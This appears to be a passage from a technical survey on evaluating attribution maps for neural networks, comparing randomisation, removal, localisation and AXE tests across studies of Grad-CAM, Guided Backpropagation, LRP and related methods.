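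The choice of network seems to be a greater obstacle. Grad-CAM's correlation with the importance of the birds' parts was 0.50 on one convolutional network and 0.10 on another, though both had learned the same birds almost perfectly. A good result on a synthetic benchmark is therefore more relevant to a user whose network has the same architecture. Findings about failures with a known cause are easier to apply elsewhere, because anyone can check whether a network weights all positions equally before using Grad-CAM, or whether a black baseline is neutral before using Integrated Gradients.

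## Where the tests agree and where they conflict

Researchers do not know the correct attribution outside constructed scenes, but they can run several kinds of test on the same maps and check whether the results agree.

The tests sometimes agree. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on a classifier of hand signs. Deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave a deletion area of 0.081, compared with 0.211 for a random order, and insertion gave 0.888, compared with 0.605. The maps also lost their sharp focus when random numbers replaced the classifier's weights. The paper concludes that the network relies on the highlighted region. However, the random order is an easy control to beat, because it removes scattered pixels rather than a solid region like Grad-CAM's.

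*Learn to Rank* (2026) trained an attribution method to do well on deletion and insertion, then compared its maps with outlines of objects in ImageNet photographs. Its maps matched the outlines better than those of two established methods and about as well as those of a third, which optimises each map separately. This is evidence against the method having merely learned which pixels confuse the network, since those pixels need not lie on the object. But if a classifier recognises most photographs by their main object, any method that finds main objects will do well on deletion and insertion as well as on localisation.

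### Guided Backpropagation under two tests

Binder and colleagues found a clear conflict between randomisation and removal tests. They used three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For the removal test, they replaced the 30 square patches with the highest average attribution in each photograph, one by one, with the same patches from a blurred copy. They recorded the fall in the class probability. The patches were 15 pixels wide in one version and 8 in another.

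Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in removal tests. But their maps changed less than those of the other three methods when Binder and colleagues randomised the networks from the output layer down.

Binder and colleagues attribute the conflict to the randomisation ranking, in which, in their view, noisy maps score too well and maps that rightly keep some structure score too badly. If they are right, low noise could explain why a method does badly on the randomisation test and well on the removal test.

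A defender of the randomisation test can reply that the removal test favours Guided Backpropagation, whose maps resemble a cleaned-up copy of the image with prominent edges. Blurring a patch removes edges and texture but largely preserves colour, so it does the most damage where there are many edges. A map that marked edges without using the classifier might therefore highlight the patches where blurring does the most damage. Binder and colleagues did not include an edge detector in the comparison, so their results cannot rule this out.

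Both results could also be right. Many ImageNet photographs show one main object, and this removal test follows only one class. A method that marks the main object whatever class the user asks about will do well, even if its map doesn't explain why the network chose that class. This would fit Nie and colleagues' finding that Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same map for different classes. A photograph of a cat and a dog could test this, because removing the patches that a class-specific method ranks highest for "tiger cat" should lower that score more than the score for "boxer".

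This last explanation seems most likely for Guided Backpropagation, because it accounts for both results and the separate evidence about classes. It is less convincing for LRP, whose behaviour depends on the rule used.

Passing the randomisation test does not guarantee that a map distinguishes between classes either. *READ* (2026) tested attribution methods on video classifiers and found that all the maps changed substantially when the weights were randomised. But the maps from Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, had correlations of 0.70 to 0.77 between the predicted class and the runner-up. Some similarity is reasonable if the two classes share evidence, but a user could learn little from such maps about why the model predicted one class rather than the other.

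### Better localisation without better removal scores

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) compared localisation tests with removal tests. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They then repeated the training with an extra objective called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), which rewards the network when flipping or cropping a scan changes the scan's Grad-CAM map in the same way. CGC does not use the tumour outlines.

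The table gives averages and standard deviations over five splits of the patients into training and test groups. Region removal divides each scan into 70 patches and removes them in order of attribution.

| Score | Better if | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | High | 27.24% ± 3.76 | 36.02% ± 4.00 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | High | 11.17% ± 1.60 | 18.01% ± 2.70 |
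| Insertion | High | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion | Low | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Region removal | High | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

Both localisation scores rose by more than twice their standard deviation. Insertion improved and deletion worsened, each by less than one standard deviation. The results therefore show neither a consistent gain nor a consistent loss in faithfulness. For one tumour type, meningioma, insertion instead worsened from 0.96 to 0.90 and deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41.

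The results for each tumour type suggest that the removal scores depend on more than the maps. With ordinary training, the maps of pituitary tumours had a pointing accuracy of only 7 per cent, but they had the best deletion score of the three types, 0.07, and the worst insertion score, 0.43. Both values would be low if the network stopped predicting "pituitary" whenever part of a scan was missing, whatever the map showed. Meningioma had high values on both tests, which would happen if the network tended to choose that class for damaged scans. Deleting patches in random order, separately for each type, would show how much of the difference between types comes from these tendencies.

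The comparison also involves two different networks. CGC may have changed how the network responds to missing pixels as well as which regions its Grad-CAM maps highlight.

The tumour is not a reliable reference region either, because earlier research on this dataset showed that a classifier can predict the tumour type from other information, such as the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. Both networks classified more than 94 per cent of pituitary tumours correctly, although less than 6 per cent of the attribution fell on the tumour. The networks may have used evidence outside the tumour, or the attribution maps may have been wrong.

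Akter and colleagues conclude only that researchers should report localisation and reliance on the marked pixels separately. Their evidence comes from one dataset, one network architecture, one attribution method and one random seed. They also did not measure whether CGC achieved its purpose of making the maps more consistent under flips and crops.

### Whether removal scores are reliable

The brain scans raise the question of whether removal scores measure anything consistently. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) used methods psychologists use to check the reliability of mental tests. It treated each attribution method as a test and each image as a rater that ranks the methods.

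Their network classified 86 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They compared the gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition (a method related to LRP), with an edge detector as a control. They removed up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, replacing them with the average colour or random colours. Separately, they calculated a score they call faithfulness, the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the fall in output when only that pixel changes.

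To see whether different images ranked the methods alike, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. The highest alpha was 0.48, so even for the most consistent score, the rankings disagreed 52 per cent as much as expected by chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. Without the edge detector, which was easy to rank, the highest alpha fell to 0.37.

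The overall ranking of methods also depended on how the test was run. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels first, gradient times input did best if the pixels were replaced with the average colour, and DeepSHAP did best if they were replaced with random colours. When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, the order reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best and gradient times input doing worst.

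They give two reasons for the reversal. An edge detector ranks large areas of even colour lowest, and replacing these with the average colour removes little information. In maps with negative scores, the pixels that count against the class are removed first. This should raise the class probability, but it was already above 0.99 for 59 per cent of the images and had almost no room to rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, the methods with negative scores did better than a random order, as they should.

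For DeepSHAP, the fall in output when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first had a correlation of 0.77 with the fall when the lowest-ranked were removed first. A large fall is good in the first test and bad in the second, so this positive correlation means the two tests tend to disagree. A likely explanation is that the predicted class of some images changes easily whichever pixels are altered, so the scores partly measure how fragile the prediction is.

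When a score ranks methods very differently from image to image, the average ranking is a poor guide to which map to trust for a new image. The score may still be valid, because one method may be more faithful for frogs and another for ships, as Jacovi and Goldberg's view of faithfulness would allow. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) applies similar checks and adds that an image that scores high for one method should score high for the others. That seems too strong, since a faithful method and a random one have no obvious reason to succeed on the same images.

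Sarpong and Commey cite these results as showing that the method that ranks highest on one score often ranks lowest on another. Tomsett and colleagues are more cautious. They tested one network on one dataset, and say their results show that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

A random order is a useful check on this. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared maps with random orders on images of semiconductor wafers. For a DenseNet, the maps did slightly worse than random on deletion (0.544, against 0.508 for a random order) and slightly better on insertion (0.501 against 0.494). Without the random control, these scores might have seemed informative about the maps. For a small Vision Transformer, the deletion area was 0.221, far below the 0.480 for a random order.

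*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) identifies at least three settings that an evaluator must choose in a typical removal test, and warns that people can use them to manipulate the results. Fixing these settings before seeing any results would prevent evaluators from choosing values that favour their own method.

### When accurate scores disagree

Removal scores can conflict even without measurement error. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model that has four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They compare three maps by infidelity, using single-feature removals, and by what happens to the score when the two highest-ranked features are kept or removed:

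| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Fall when only these remain (low is better) | Fall when these are removed (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different map is best under each criterion. The map in the top row gives the exact effect of removing each feature alone, so its infidelity is zero. But removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the score by 19, while their separate effects add up to only 3.

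Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight published criteria and find that they test three kinds of claim:

- **Prediction:** the attribution scores predict how the output changes.
- **Dependence:** changing the marked features changes the output.
- **Support:** the marked features are enough to keep the output high, or changing the others makes little difference.

Readers cannot tell from a map alone which of these claims is intended. Shanklin and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators should choose a criterion based on how people will use the explanation. For example, a map that marked only the face of one seal in Dabkowski and Gal's photograph would pass a test of support but could fail a test of dependence.

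Their main example is a notice explaining why a lender refused someone credit. US law requires such notices to give the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons by Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors that differ. Suppose that a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points.

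If the purpose is to help applicants find errors in their records, the notice leaves out the most useful information. Measuring each factor alone also fails in some cases. When either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the notice's purpose is a reason to compare applicants with someone close to the approval threshold, but does not determine how to divide joint effects.

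The argument explains why no single removal score can be best for every use. It does not account for all the inconsistency that Tomsett and colleagues found, because two fill colours can be different ways of testing the same claim. It also covers only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs, so it cannot resolve the conflict between removal and randomisation, which changes the model.

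### AXE: testing without references or altered inputs

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) objects to both main ways of judging a map. One of them, comparing the map with a fixed reference, does not take the model into account. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) develops this point for Rashomon sets, which are sets of models that make similar predictions in different ways. If two classifiers recognise the same object from different pixels, a score based on the "correct" region will be highest for the same map in both cases.

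They object to tests that alter inputs, arguing that a model's behaviour on unrealistic data should not affect the explanation of a real prediction. Such tests can also favour methods that make the same assumptions. For example, evaluators might add Gaussian noise to an input and measure the squared error between the model's outputs and those predicted from the attribution map. LIME can fit its scores to minimise the same error, so it would do well by design.

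Their alternative, AXE, asks whether the features marked as important are enough to predict the model's output from other real examples:

1. For each example, select the $n$ features with the largest absolute attribution.
2. Find the $k$ nearest examples in the dataset, comparing only those features.
3. Predict the model's output from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Report how often the prediction matches the model's actual output.

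In their example, the data form four clusters, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model outputs 1 if the first feature is positive and 0 otherwise. For a point at (2, 2), an explanation that marks the first feature leads to neighbours that all have an output of 1, so AXE gives it a score close to 1. An explanation that marks the second feature leads to neighbours with a mixture of both outputs, and its score is about 0.5. A test that changes the first feature only slightly cannot distinguish the two explanations, because the output stays at 1 until that feature falls to zero.

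Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE on models built to mislead LIME and SHAP. These models use a protected feature, such as race or gender, to make decisions about real people, but use a harmless feature on the artificial examples that LIME or SHAP generates, so the explanation hides the discrimination. The researchers wrote explanations that named either the protected feature or a harmless one and checked which scored higher on AXE.

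They compared AXE with two removal-style scores. PGI measures how much the output changes when the most important features change, and PGU does the same for the least important ones, where a small change is better. Across ten combinations of model and explanation method on data about credit and crime, the numbers of failures were:

| Test | Failures out of 10 |
|---|---|
| AXE | 0 |
| PGI | 3 |
| PGU | 7 |

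AXE scored the protected feature at 0.955 to 1.000 and the innocent features at 0.680 to 0.765. This is good evidence that altered inputs can distort an evaluation as well as an explanation. But it is an easy case for AXE, because one feature determined almost every decision and the innocent features were much worse at predicting the decisions.

A more basic limitation of AXE is that it measures whether a feature predicts the output, not whether the model uses it. In the polar bear example, "snow" and "bear" both predict the classifier's output perfectly, so AXE would give the same score to an explanation that names either one. More generally, its score depends only on the dataset, the explanations and the model's outputs for that dataset. If two models give identical outputs for different reasons, AXE must score any explanation the same for both. To find out which reason a model uses, researchers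 have to test it on unusual inputs that separate features that normally occur together.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE only on tables. Extending it to photographs would be difficult because a pixel has no fixed meaning. The same pixel may show a cat's ear in one image and sky in the next, so similar values at the marked pixels need not indicate similar evidence.

### Combining randomisation and localisation

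Randomisation and localisation tests can also give opposite results, and each result can have several causes. In the table below, a map passes the randomisation test if randomisation changes it clearly more than a repeat run on the same model would. It passes the localisation test if it does clearly better than chance. The chance level can be high. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a random point falls inside the object's box 61 per cent of the time.

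| | Passes localisation | Fails localisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes randomisation** | The classifier uses the object and the map shows this. Or the map responds to the weights and finds the object, but misses other evidence that the classifier uses. | The classifier uses the background and the map shows this. Or the map is noisy, or too coarse for a small object. |
| **Fails randomisation** | The method marks prominent objects or edges whatever the model has learned. Or the object still drives the partly random model, so a faithful map should change little. | The method copies image structure outside the object or gives a fixed pattern. Or the classifier uses the background, which still drives the partly random model. |
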